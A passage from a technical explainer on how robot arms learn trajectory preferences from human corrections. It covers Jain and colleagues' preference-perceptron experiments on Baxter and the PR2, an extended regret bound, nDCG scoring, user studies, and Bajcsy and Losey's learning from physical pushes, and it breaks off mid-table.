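Because an untrained robot may propose to carry a knife past somebody's face, Jain and colleagues had users watch the proposals in a simulator before the arm moved. Users could then pick a better trajectory from the robot's list, physically move the arm, or drag a point on a screen. The regret guarantee covers the first method, but the other two can violate a condition that its proof requires.

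### Picking from the list

The robot has already sorted its candidate set by score, so it can show the user the list. The user watches the trajectories on a touch screen, starting with the highest-scoring one, and taps the first that is better than it. The robot treats that trajectory as the improvement, ȳ. Jain and colleagues call this re-ranking. In one of their examples, the user taps the second of three trajectories for an egg carton.

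Users need no skill with robots to re-rank trajectories, because they only have to judge what they see in the simulator. Re-ranking can be slow because users watch the trajectories one at a time, so the researchers suggested showing several at once.

A more serious limit is that the user can choose only from trajectories the planner has sampled. Suppose every candidate takes the knife too close to the customer, and the robot has ranked them correctly, with the least bad one first. No other trajectory on the list is better than the top one, so the user has nothing to tap and the weights don't change. The robot will propose something equally bad next time, unless the planner samples a better path.

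### Moving a waypoint

When a user takes hold of Baxter's wrist, the arm feels weightless, as in hand-guiding. The user moves it to a new configuration, which replaces one waypoint of the proposed trajectory. Jain and colleagues call this zero-G feedback.

Correcting a trajectory takes the user much less work than giving a full demonstration. The 2013 paper by Jain and colleagues compares zero-G feedback with keyframe demonstration, in which an expert shows the robot a sequence of optimal waypoints instead of a continuous motion. With zero-G feedback, the user only has to improve one waypoint, and the new waypoint need not be optimal.

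This is most useful at the start, when an untrained robot's list may contain few trajectories worth tapping, and near the end, when the user likes the top trajectory except for a small fault. It also helps when every trajectory in the list is bad. By moving a single waypoint away from the customer, the user creates a trajectory that the planner never sampled, and the update then raises the weight on distance. The update changes only how the robot scores trajectories, not how the planner samples them, so the next proposal improves only if the new sample contains a better path.

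The PR2's hardware does not allow zero-G feedback, so Jain and colleagues built an on-screen version for it. The user drags a marker in a three-dimensional view to move a waypoint to a better place, for example so that a bowl of water no longer passes over anything a spill could damage. This serves the same purposes as zero-G feedback, but users found it harder to adjust the joints on a screen than to move a real arm.

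The methods also differ in how much of the trajectory they change at once. A trajectory chosen from elsewhere on the list may differ in both route and posture, and the update treats every difference as an improvement. Moving one waypoint leaves the others in place, so the update is more likely to reflect what the user wanted to fix.

### Better feedback, fewer rounds

On the checkout tasks, Jain and colleagues compared three versions of re-ranking with a robot that started from zero weights:

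- The user taps the first trajectory that is better than the top one.
- The user watches the top five and taps the best.
- The user watches five random candidates and taps the best of those. This imitates a robot that cannot afford to search for its highest-scoring trajectory.

The robot needed more rounds to reach a given nDCG@1 with the third version, which used random candidates, than with the first two. The researchers attribute the difference to informativeness, α, and argue that the robot eventually learns in all three cases because α is above zero in each. For the random version, this is plausible only if the five candidates include a better trajectory often enough.

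α can differ between the first two versions. Suppose the top five trajectories have utilities of 0.60, 0.55, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.70, and the best in the whole candidate set has 0.98. A user who taps the first trajectory that improves on the top one chooses the third, which closes 13 percent of the gap between the top one and the best. A user who watches all five chooses the fourth and closes 79 percent of the gap, but has to watch two more trajectories.

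In the first round, five random candidates are as good as the top five, because the weights are all zero and the ranking is arbitrary. As the weights improve, more good trajectories reach the top five, while a random five is no better than before. If one candidate in ten is good, five random candidates will include none of the good ones 59 percent of the time.

The random version measures the effect of weaker feedback, not what happens when the robot fails to find its highest-scoring trajectory. If the robot proposes the highest-scoring of the five, nothing the user taps can have a higher score, so the experiment does not test the condition in the proof.

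### When the user's trajectory outscores the proposal

The regret proof requires that the user's correction ȳ never score higher than the robot's proposed trajectory y under the robot's current weights. This always holds for re-ranking, because the user picks ȳ from a list in which y has the top score, but it can fail when the user moves the arm by hand.

In the earlier example of the knife at the checkout, the robot ended up with weights of (0.5, 0.3). Suppose its planner now samples A and B but misses C. The robot proposes B, which scores 0.49, and the user moves the arm to C, which scores 0.59. The robot's weights already favoured C, so the mistake came from the planner and the weights needed no correction.

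The shortfall, δ, is the amount by which the user's trajectory outscores the robot's proposal under the current weights, or zero if it does not. Here δ is 0.10. The robot can calculate δ because δ measures a fault in the robot's search in units of the robot's own score, whereas slack measures a fault in the feedback in units of the user's hidden utility.

Jain and colleagues do not treat this case, but repeating their proof with δ in it gives an answer. As before, Δ is the difference that one round adds to the weights, and R is the upper limit on the length of a feature list, which they call C. The squared length after an update is

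‖w + Δ‖² = ‖w‖² + 2 w · Δ + ‖Δ‖² ≤ ‖w‖² + 2δ + 4R²

The original proof drops the middle term because it cannot be positive. Now it can be as large as 2δ. The weights start at zero, so the final weights W satisfy

‖W‖² ≤ 4R²T + 2 × (sum of the shortfalls)

The rest of the proof does not depend on how the robot chose its proposal, so it goes through unchanged:

average regret ≤ ‖w*‖ × √(4R²T + 2 × sum of the shortfalls) / (αT) + (average slack) / α

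This is a consequence of the proof and not a published theorem. With no shortfalls, it reduces to the original bound.

### How much shortfall the bound can absorb

If no shortfall exceeds some fixed amount d, the sum is at most dT, and the first term becomes ‖w*‖√(4R² + 2d)/(α√T). The average regret still falls as 1/√T, but with a larger constant. Shortfalls of 2R² in every round would raise this term by 41 percent, and doubling the number of rounds would offset the increase.

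However, a planner that samples without using the weights is unlikely to keep the shortfalls below a fixed amount. Doubling the weights doubles every score, and therefore the shortfall. If the planner keeps missing good trajectories by about the same distance in feature values, the shortfalls grow with the weights, and larger shortfalls let the weights grow faster.

Suppose δ is at most c times the current length of the weights. After one round, the squared length is then at most

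(‖w‖ + c)² + 4R²

so each shortfall can add c to the length, on top of the usual growth. If m of the T rounds have a shortfall, the final length is at most cm + 2R√T, and

average regret ≤ ‖w*‖ × (c × m/T + 2R/√T) / α + (average slack) / α

The first part of this bound depends on the share of rounds that have a shortfall, so more practice does not reduce that part if the share stays the same. The table uses the values from the knife example (R = 1.08, ‖w*‖ = 1 and α = 0.74) and assumes no slack.

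| Shortfall | Bound after 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.029 | 0 |
| At most 0.1 in every round | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0 |
| At most 0.1 × length of the weights, in every round | 0.43 | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| At most 0.1 × length of the weights, in one round in ten | 0.31 | 0.043 | 0.014 |

A program that guarantees 90 percent of the highest possible score belongs in the third row, because the 10 percent shortfall grows with the weights.

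Here the robot can also behave worse, which a weaker bound alone does not imply. Suppose the planner only ever finds A at the first counter. Each time, the user moves the arm to B, and the robot adds (0.5, −0.2) to its weights. After the first correction, the robot already scores B above A, so repeating the correction teaches it nothing new. But it keeps adding the same difference, and after 20 rounds its weights are (10, −4).

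The robot then reaches the narrow counter, where the better trajectory, D, differs from E only in being smoother. In the original example, a single correction made the weight on smoothness positive. Here the planner's failure at the earlier counter has left that weight at −4, and each correction adds 0.5, so the user has to correct the robot at least eight times.

The robot could avoid this by checking δ before each update. If the user's trajectory already outscores the proposal, the robot can keep its weights unchanged and add the trajectory to the candidate set for that task. This restores the original limit on the weights. However, the guarantee covers only the rounds in which the robot updates its weights, and the regret in the other rounds depends on the planner.

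### Regret compared with what?

The shortfall also affects what regret means. Jain and colleagues define y* as the trajectory that maximises the user's hidden score, but their robot ranks only a sample of trajectories.

If users only re-rank trajectories, one can treat the candidate set as part of the context and let y* be its best member. The guarantee then holds without any shortfall. But a robot whose candidates are all bad has zero regret if it proposes the best of them. In the knife example, a robot that has sampled only A has zero regret by this measure, although A is 0.38 worse than C.

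If y* is the best of all the trajectories the arm could follow, the same robot has a regret of 0.38. A user who can only re-rank trajectories cannot reduce this regret. Their failure to improve the trajectory counts as slack, as it does for the tired user who changes nothing, and this slack adds the whole gap back into the bound.

Hand corrections make the wider comparison, which includes trajectories that the planner missed, more sensible because a person can move the arm to those trajectories. They also introduce shortfalls. The published nDCG scores use the narrower comparison, which covers only trajectories that the planner found, so a high score does not show that any of them were good.

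### Showing slightly altered proposals

Re-ranking shares a weakness with clicks on search results, because in both cases the user can only disagree with the order shown. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) explains that comparing a clicked result with the ones the user skipped is accurate, but can reveal only preferences that oppose the presented order.

Suppose the robot has only two trajectories, P and Q, and the user prefers P but makes a mistake in one round out of ten. While P is ranked first, the user approves it by doing nothing, so the weights do not change. A mistaken tap on Q reduces P's lead in score, and no tap can increase it. The lead therefore never exceeds the size of one correction, however often the user has approved P, and a single mistake can erase it.

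The robot could alter its proposals slightly, as in *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*, and put Q on top in one round out of five. When the user then taps P, P's lead grows. On average, the lead would grow by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 corrections per round and shrink by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, a net gain of 0.1. After 100 rounds, P would lead by about ten corrections, and an occasional mistake would no longer matter.

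Perturbing the proposal breaks the same condition as moving a trajectory by hand. When the robot deliberately shows Q and the user taps P, the feedback outscores the proposal, and the condition fails by the difference between their scores. The preference perceptron's guarantee therefore does not automatically carry over. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* proves its own bounds on average regret. The method succeeded on benchmark data and on the live search engine, which suggests that it is worth departing somewhat from the highest-scoring output when the feedback is biased.

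The disadvantage is that users see worse proposals. In the example, the robot shows the inferior trajectory first in a fifth of all rounds, more often than the user makes mistakes. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* describes randomising what users see as a principled way to deal with biased clicks, but one that lowers the quality of the rankings. It instead presents a statistical correction for the bias that uses clicks on ordinary rankings. If a robot's users watch proposals in a simulator first, a perturbed trajectory would waste some of their time but would not move a real knife closer to them.

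### Learning with local improvements

*Coactive Critiquing*, like Shivaswamy and Joachims, cites Goetschalckx and colleagues for coactive learning without exact maximisation. In their setting, the expert makes a series of small changes that each raise the utility by at least κ. The learner only has to find an output whose score no single change of the kind available to the expert would raise, even if another output scores higher.

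This local condition alone does not prevent shortfalls, because several changes together may produce an output that the learner scores above its own. Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore assume separately that the learner scores its own solution above the expert's. To ensure this, they explain, the learner can record every intermediate solution and learn from the last one that it scores below its own proposal. At least one exists, because the first change cannot have raised the learner's score.

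Suppose an expert makes three changes to a proposal that the learner scores at 0.30:

| Solution | Expert's utility | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After one change | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| After two changes | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| After three changes | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The final solution gains 0.28 in utility, but learning from it would involve a shortfall of 0.05. The learner uses the second change instead, which gains only 0.20, but the limit on the length of its weight vector still holds.

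To use this method, a robot arm would need two things that the Cornell system did not have. First, the robot would have to adjust its chosen trajectory until no small movement of a waypoint raised the score. Trajectories produced by a sampling planner rarely meet this requirement. Second, the robot would have to record each of the user's adjustments separately. A continuous recording of the arm would not work, because the method assumes that each step is an improvement, and a knife may pass through worse positions on its way to a better one.

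Goetschalckx and colleagues analysed four ways of updating the weights. All four add a multiple of the feature difference, and none changes the weights when the expert accepts the proposal. The two passive-aggressive rules change the weights just enough for the expert's solution to beat the proposal by a chosen margin.

| Update rule | Multiple or margin | Bound on the expert's average number of changes |
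|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | Multiple of 1 | 2R‖w*‖ / (κ√T) |
| Cost-sensitive perceptron | Multiple equal to the number of changes | 4R²‖w*‖² / (κ²T) |
| Passive-aggressive | Margin of 1 | 4R²‖w*‖² / (κ²√T) |
| Cost-sensitive passive-aggressive | Margin equal to the number of changes | 4R²‖w*‖² / (κ²√T) |

Both the ordinary and the cost-sensitive perceptron keep the total number of changes to at most 4R²‖w*‖²/κ², however long they run. The published bound for the ordinary perceptron doesn't show this fixed limit, because it allows the weights to grow in every round, although they change only in rounds where the expert makes a change. Counting only those rounds, as in the earlier limit of 400 corrections, gives the fixed limit. The cost-sensitive perceptron still has a somewhat stronger guarantee, because the same limit also applies when the number of changes in each round is squared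 before summing.

Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the rules with simulated experts on four problems. For the three route problems, they ran each experiment with and without an extra feature available only to the expert, which made the feedback noisy for the learner.

| Problem | What the expert could change | Rule with the least effort |
|---|---|---|
| Path between opposite corners of a seven-dimensional cube | The order of three successive moves | Cost-sensitive perceptron |
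| Round trip through 20 points | Two links of the route at a time | Cost-sensitive perceptron |
| Four routes that together cover 40 points | Two links of a route at a time | Cost-sensitive perceptron, but only with the hidden feature |
| Web search results | The order of two neighbouring results | Preference perceptron |

The cube is the closest match to an arm moved by hand. The solver looked only two steps ahead, while the expert could rearrange three moves and so could find improvements that the solver missed. The expert would therefore have had some work to do even if the learner had known the true weights. Learning still reduced the expert's effort, and the cost-sensitive perceptron reduced it most.

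The passive-aggressive rules did poorly, although they often do well in ordinary classification. They always correct the latest mistake in full, so a change the expert made because of a hidden feature can move the weights far from the right values.

The cost-sensitive perceptron did worst of all on the four routes without the hidden feature. The researchers suspected that the first few solutions needed so many changes that the resulting updates moved the weights too far, and that later, smaller updates took a long time to correct this. They tested the idea on the web search data by capping the expert's changes per query at a random number between 5 and 15. The cost-sensitive perceptron then did almost as well as the ordinary one. A robot that gave more weight to laborious corrections would probably need a similar cap, because its first proposals need the most work.

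## What the Baxter and PR2 experiments found

Between 2013 and 2015, Jain and colleagues tested the TPP on tasks for Baxter and the PR2. They measured how well its rankings agreed with experts' ratings, then had seven people train the robots.

### The tasks and the ratings

Baxter had 16 tasks at a grocery checkout, and the PR2 had 35 household tasks. Jain and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by whether the carried object, its surroundings or people nearby mattered most. At the checkout, typical items in these groups were a flower vase, a carton of eggs and a knife.

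The object mattered most in 20 of the 35 household tasks that Jain and colleagues describe. In these, the robot moved something such as a glass of water, inserted something such as a pen into a holder, or poured a drink. In another eight, it carried a heavy object near a glass table or a liquid near electronics. A person was nearby in the remaining seven, of which two involved a sharp object and five involved something hot.

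Each test began with the robot already holding the object. The researchers placed other objects around it so that a straight path would not work.

Experts rated 1,300 checkout trajectories and 2,100 household trajectories on a subjective scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was best. The expert who rated the household trajectories did not know which features the robot used to score them, and so could not have tailored the ratings to match.

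The TPP never received these ratings. In each round of the household tests, its feedback was the first trajectory on its list that was better than the top one. The expert's ratings presumably decided which trajectory was better. If so, the feedback contained no mistakes and always closed at least a quarter of the rating gap between the top trajectory and the best candidate, because each improvement gained at least one point and the gap can't exceed four. Real users may well give less reliable feedback.

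### How nDCG scores a ranking

For the top k places, the formula for nDCG is:

DCG@k = the sum, over places i from 1 to k, of (rating in place i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best order)

The first three places have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Suppose a robot has only three candidates, with ratings of 5, 3 and 1.

| Ratings in the robot's order | DCG@3 | nDCG@3 | nDCG@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
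| 5, 3, 1 | 7.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 6.65 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 5.39 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The last order is backwards but still scores 0.73 at k = 3, because all three trajectories count toward the score in any position. A random order would average 0.86. In a longer list, good candidates can rank below the top three, and the score can fall further. It can't fall below 0.20, because the lowest rating is 1 rather than 0.

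The same problem affects search engine evaluation. Karmaker and Feng (2022), in *Joint Upper & Lower Bound Normalization for IR Evaluation*, point out that a random order scores highly when most results are good. They propose correcting each score for what a random order would get. They also use a version of the formula that gives high ratings much more weight. The backward list would score 0.58 with that version.

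nDCG@1 is easier to interpret. If a trajectory's rating is taken as its utility, 1 − nDCG@1 is the regret as a share of the best rating. When the best candidate has a 5, an average nDCG@1 of 0.89 means that the robot's choices have an average rating of 4.45, and the average regret is 0.55 points. Jain and colleagues recommend nDCG@1 for robots that act on their own and nDCG@3 for robots that a person supervises.

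### Learning each task from scratch

The table compares the TPP with three other methods. The geometric planner checks only for collisions, and the hand-coded planner also follows rules the researchers wrote. Maximum margin planning learns from the same kind of feedback as the TPP but treats it as optimal. Both learning methods started each task without earlier training. The figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, and all columns except the last give nDCG@1.

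| Robot and method | Object | Surroundings | People nearby | Mean | Mean nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter, geometric | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Baxter, hand-coded | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Baxter, maximum margin | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Baxter, TPP | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| PR2, geometric | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| PR2, hand-coded | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
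| PR2, maximum margin | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| PR2, TPP | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The TPP scored highest in every group on both robots. Its averages include the earliest rounds, when its ranking was still arbitrary, so by the end it was scoring higher than those averages.

The geometric planner ignores preferences, so its score serves as a rough baseline. On a scale where this planner gets 0 and the best candidate gets 1, the TPP would average 0.82 on Baxter and 0.76 on the PR2. The hand-coded planner would get 0.28 and 0.10, and maximum margin planning 0.08 and 0.26. The TPP's lead is therefore larger than it appears from the original scores.

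The PR2 results came first, and a reviewer doubted that the features would suit other robots. Jain and colleagues replied that they had since trained Baxter with the same algorithm and features. The similar scores on the two robots are some evidence that the method does not depend on one particular arm.

The means give each group equal weight, so the PR2's seven tasks with people count as much as its 20 tasks about the object. Weighting every task equally would raise the TPP's mean on the PR2 from 0.85 to 0.88 and maximum margin planning's from 0.54 to 0.64.

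With people nearby, the TPP scored 0.90 on Baxter and 0.78 on the PR2, while no other method scored above 0.40. The hand-coded planner scored barely higher than the geometric one in these tasks, so its rules probably covered people poorly. A rule to keep knives away from people is not hard to write, and a more thorough programmer might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is a better test of these rules than of hand-coding in general.

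A score of 0.90 also doesn't show that the robot was safe. If the best candidate is always rated 5, a robot that picks a 5 in seven trials and a 1 in the eighth has an average nDCG@1 of 0.90. When the robot is moving a knife near a customer, that eighth trajectory matters more than the average. A count of how often the blade came within a fixed distance of a person would have been more informative, but the researchers did not publish one.

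### Why treating improvements as optimal hurts

Maximum margin planning was designed to learn from an expert's examples. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) used it to plan routes for outdoor mobile robots. Designers often know which route such a robot should take, but not which costs would make a planner choose it. The program learned to follow roads in another part of the map when the example route kept to the road, and it planned a stealthier route there when the example was stealthier.

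The method looks for weights under which the example, e, beats every other path y by a margin:

w · φ(x, e) ≥ w · φ(x, y) + L(y, e)

L measures how much y differs from the example, for instance by counting the places that y visits and e does not. The more a path differs from the example, the further below the example it must score. Among the weights that meet these conditions, the method chooses the shortest weight vector.

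Sometimes no weights can satisfy every constraint, so the program allows some violations but penalizes them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that this makes the method usable with imperfect experts. Without this allowance, the only solution might be to set all the weights to zero. Even with it, the objective is still to make every example the best path.

Ratliff and colleagues also described an online version, in which the learner suggests a path and then sees the correct one, or a correction of its suggestion. Jain and colleagues adapted this idea to robot arms. Their program ranked sampled trajectories as the TPP did, but after each correction it retrained an SVM on all the corrections so far, treating each as the best trajectory for its task. For L, they used the distance between the two feature lists. They chose the penalty for violations in hindsight, which gave the method an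 advantage.

In the example of the knife at the checkout, the user replaced trajectory A with B. The TPP's update then gave weights of (0.5, −0.2), and the next time the robot proposed C, the best of the three trajectories.

Maximum margin planning requires B to beat A by 0.54 and to beat C by 0.71. If violations are penalized heavily enough, the weights come out at about (2.74, 4.15), which favor smoothness over distance, unlike the user. The robot then proposes B. If the user now moves the arm to C, the program has to make C beat B by 0.71 while still making B beat C by the same amount, which no weights can do. In this small example, the comparisons with A determine the weights, which end up proportional to (0.5, −0.2). The robot needs two corrections to learn what the TPP learned from one, and the false requirement that B beat C stays in its training data.

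Jain and colleagues explain the low scores the same way: the program collects more and more examples that contradict one another. On the PR2, it scored no better than the geometric planner in tasks about surroundings or people, and training it on other tasks beforehand gave it little advantage there. It scored much higher, 0.83, in the PR2's tasks about the object, so assuming optimal feedback isn't always so harmful. Perhaps the corrections in those tasks were closer to optimal.

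The assumption probably contributed more to the poor performance than the SVM did. An SVM that treated the same kind of feedback as comparisons did about as well as the preference perceptron in Shivaswamy and Joachims's noise-free web-search simulations. Testing a similar SVM on the robots would have settled the question, but the published comparison does not include one. The robot experiments also do not show how maximum margin planning would perform with good demonstrations, which it was designed for.

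### New objects and new surroundings

Jain and colleagues tested whether training on some tasks helps with others. They trained the TPP on similar tasks, then gave it a new one with a different object (a cup instead of a bowl, for example), different surroundings, or both.

In all three cases, the pre-trained robot started with a higher nDCG@3 than an untrained one. After 20 corrections, the two robots did equally well. Tasks were hardest when both the object and the surroundings were new. On the PR2, new surroundings were harder than a new object, perhaps because they change more of the features.

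Earlier training therefore reduced the number of corrections needed but did not improve the final ranking. This reduction is still useful because the people in the user study gave only five or six corrections per task.

The researchers also trained a ranking SVM directly on the experts' ratings of other tasks. They did not consider this practical, since nobody could rate so many trajectories for every robot. On new tasks, the SVM started ahead of every other method, but the TPP overtook it after about five corrections.

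This comparison favours the TPP in that it received corrections on the new task, while the SVM ranked that task's trajectories once and learned nothing more. The result suggests that a few corrections on the current task can be more useful than many ratings from similar tasks. It does not show that five corrections are more useful than a demonstration, because a demonstration of the new task would also provide information about it. Jain and colleagues regard learning from demonstration as a special case of their SVM, but they collected no demonstrations to compare.

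### Seven people train the robots

Five undergraduates trained Baxter and two trained the PR2. None had any connection to the research. The two PR2 users already knew the software for moving waypoints on a screen, which the researchers considered necessary for that robot.

Each user received ten tasks, one at a time, and gave feedback until satisfied with the robot's top trajectory. Users could re-rank trajectories or correct waypoints. Afterwards, they rated their own trajectories and those of the other users from 1 to 5. In the PR2 study, users did not know who had trained each trajectory. The table gives averages per task.

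| User | Re-rankings | Waypoint corrections | Minutes | Rating of own trajectories | Rating of others' trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Baxter 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Baxter 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Baxter 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Baxter 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| PR2 1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | – | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| PR2 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | – | 4.1 | 4.1 |

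On average, a Baxter user needed about three re-rankings, two hand corrections and 5.5 minutes per task, or roughly a minute for each piece of feedback. User 1 had the strictest preferences and some early trouble with the system, and took the longest. The researchers did not report times for the PR2 because its on-screen corrections required experienced users.

In one task, the robot first planned to carry a bowl of water over a person, but after six pieces of feedback it learned a path that did not pass over them. In another, it learned to carry a carton of eggs close to the table.

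Jain and colleagues suspect that users re-ranked more often because tapping a trajectory is easier than adjusting an arm's joints. Users may also need more re-rankings because each one achieves less. They made more waypoint corrections on the harder tasks, where they probably needed to fix a particular fault precisely. This trend is only suggestive, because the researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty informally, from experts' opinions.

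The users stopped when they were satisfied, but the Baxter users rated their own results only 3.8 out of 5 on average, and User 4's average was 3.0. Some may have stopped because they were tired, or because the planner had found nothing better.

By the users' ratings, the robot also needed about five pieces of feedback to overtake the SVM trained on experts' ratings. This was nearly all the feedback an average user gave for a task. Baxter users 4 and 5 gave the SVM's trajectories low ratings, which may mean their preferences differed from the expert's. If so, the nDCG scores partly reflect the preferences of whoever rated the trajectories.

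### Did people prefer the robot they had trained?

If preferences differ a lot between people, users should rate their own trajectories higher than other users' trajectories. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 between the two ratings on Baxter and conclude that preferences varied only slightly.

That figure is an average of absolute differences, so it does not reflect their direction. The five differences are 0.2, 0.7, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2, but users 1 and 4 rated other people's trajectories higher. With direction included, users rated their own trajectories only 0.24 points higher on average. Individual ratings varied much more, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.4 points. On the PR2, the two ratings were almost identical.

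Three of the five Baxter users preferred their own results. If each user had been equally likely to prefer either, at least three would have preferred their own half of the time. The study therefore provides hardly any evidence that the robots learned personal tastes, though differences between people were one reason for learning from the user. The robots may mostly have learned preferences that nearly everybody shares, such as keeping water away from a person's head. The ten tasks may also have left little room for personal taste. User 3, whose two ratings differed by 1.2 points, may be a real exception.

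### What so few users can establish

The first version of the study had only the two PR2 users, and a reviewer called it "of limited significance". Jain and colleagues replied that they meant it to show that people could give this kind of feedback to a complicated arm. They added that the larger Baxter study had produced similar results.

Even five participants is a small number for this field. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covers 84 studies with a median of 36 participants. According to Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues in *Have I got the power?* (2022), most papers at recent human-robot interaction conferences report no power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect.

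A few users are enough for the purpose that Jain and colleagues gave in their reply. If seven people can each train a robot on ten tasks, the system works for at least some people. The numbers are much less reliable as estimates for the public. Undergraduates may learn such an interface faster than the average shopper or cashier, and with only five users, leaving out one slow person, user 1, would lower the average time from 5.5 to 5.0 minutes.

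Nobody taught the same tasks by full demonstration, so the study can't show how much effort coactive feedback saves. The researchers did not measure α for their users either. They could have estimated it by having each user rate the proposal, the improved trajectory and the best candidate, which would also have shown how often people made a trajectory worse by mistake. The robots improved with people's feedback, but without these estimates it is unclear how closely that feedback met the conditions of the regret guarantee.

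Users watched the robot's proposed trajectories in a simulator first, so they mostly judged an animation. A person standing beside the arm might object to a speed or a distance that looked acceptable on a screen.

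## Learning from a push while the robot moves

The users who trained Baxter and the PR2 corrected a trajectory before the arm carried it out. People who work beside a robot may notice a fault only when it is moving, and then they can push the arm. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) described an arm that learns from such a push and changes the rest of its movement.

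In an example from Bajcsy and colleagues, a robot arm carries a mug from a cabinet to a table, high enough that the mug would break if it fell. A person pushes the gripper down. Arms that are safe to touch commonly use impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if springs and dampers tied it to its planned path. Such an arm yields to the push but rises again when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. The researchers wanted the arm to stay low after a brief push.

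### From a push to a new path

The robot first infers which trajectory the person wants. It starts from its planned trajectory, y, and bends it in the direction of the push:

ȳ = y + μGu

Here u contains the force of the push at the current waypoint and zeros at the others. The matrix G spreads the push to the neighbouring waypoints, and μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path. The start and the goal stay fixed.

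Suppose a trajectory has eleven waypoints, numbered 0 to 10, and a sideways push moves waypoint 5 by 10 centimetres. One version of G keeps the changes between successive waypoints small by moving waypoints 1 to 9 by 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 centimetres. If G did not spread the push, only waypoint 5 would move and the path would have a spike. Bajcsy and colleagues used a version of G based on acceleration.

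The robot then compares the features of the bent trajectory with those of its plan and updates its weights:

w becomes w + η[φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)]

The designers choose the step size, η, which is a positive number. An optimisation program then finds the trajectory with the highest score under the new weights, and the arm follows it. The robot repeats this process at every time step while the push lasts.

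Because the robot changes its weights and not just its path, one push can affect parts of the movement that the person never touched. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with a robot that only bends its path. In a simulation, a person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. The other robot changed only the nearby part of its path after each push, so the person had to correct it more often and use more effort.

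They also explain why the robot replans the whole trajectory from the start, including the part it has already covered. If every new plan began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist a push. The person then couldn't feel where the planned path led, or tell whether it needed another correction.

### The same update from a different argument

Losey and colleagues note that their update would be the preference perceptron's if ȳ were the original trajectory with a single corrected waypoint. They arrive at it by modelling the person, however, and not by bounding regret. In their model, people are more likely to intend a trajectory the higher its utility and the less effort it takes to reach from the robot's plan. After some approximations, the most probable weights are those that maximise

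(sum over all pushes of w · Δ) − ‖w − w₀‖² / (2η)

where Δ is the feature difference for one push and w₀ is the robot's initial list of weights. The first term favours weights that score the inferred trajectories above the planned ones, and the second keeps the weights close to where they started. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = w₀ + η × (sum of all Δ), which is the update above applied to every push in turn. Effort has no influence on the result because its penalty does not depend on w.

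One of the approximations is to keep a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible list of weights. In a simulation simple enough for the fuller calculation, this raised regret only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.62, on a scale relative to a robot that does not learn.

| | Preference perceptron on the Cornell robots | Learning from a push |
|---|---|---|
| Improved trajectory | The user picks it or makes it | The robot infers it from a force |
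| Time of the update | Between movements | During the movement |
| Search for the best trajectory | Ranks sampled candidates | Optimises one trajectory |
| Step size | Has no effect when all weights start at zero | Affects how soon the robot changes its path |

The step size matters because the robot starts with a fixed weight on the length of its path, and the learned weight must outweigh it. In the earlier example with the cup and the laptop, the robot took the detour once its weight on liquid above electronics fell below about −1.33. If each update lowers the share of waypoints above the laptop by 0.1, the robot needs 14 updates with η = 1 but only two with η = 10. The larger step also makes an accidental push change the weight more.

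Bajcsy and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for their method. The preference perceptron's proof requires the proposed trajectory to score at least as high as the feedback under the current weights, which is true if the optimiser finds the best trajectory. The proof also requires the feedback to improve on the proposal, allowing for some slack. Losey and colleagues assume that it does.

This assumption is harder to defend for a push than for a waypoint the user placed deliberately, because the person pushing never sees ȳ and so cannot reject it. Someone who pushes a cup clear of a laptop may not notice that the bent path later carries it over a phone. Any such error in guessing the person's intent adds to the slack, even if they pushed in exactly the right direction.

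The strength and timing of the push also matter. A harder push bends the path further and changes the weights more. With the version of G in the example above, a push at waypoint 9 bends the path 36 percent as much as an equally strong push at waypoint 5.

### Ten people push an arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint arm with ten people from the university community at Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three tasks. It started each task with the wrong weights, so it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or took it over a laptop. Each participant attempted every task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control alone.

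With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time touching the arm, and the arm's movement was closer to the desired one. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). The published statistics seem to treat the 120 attempts as if each came from a different person, which would make these results look more certain than they are. However, the survey compared each person's two sets of answers and also showed large differences. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

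| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
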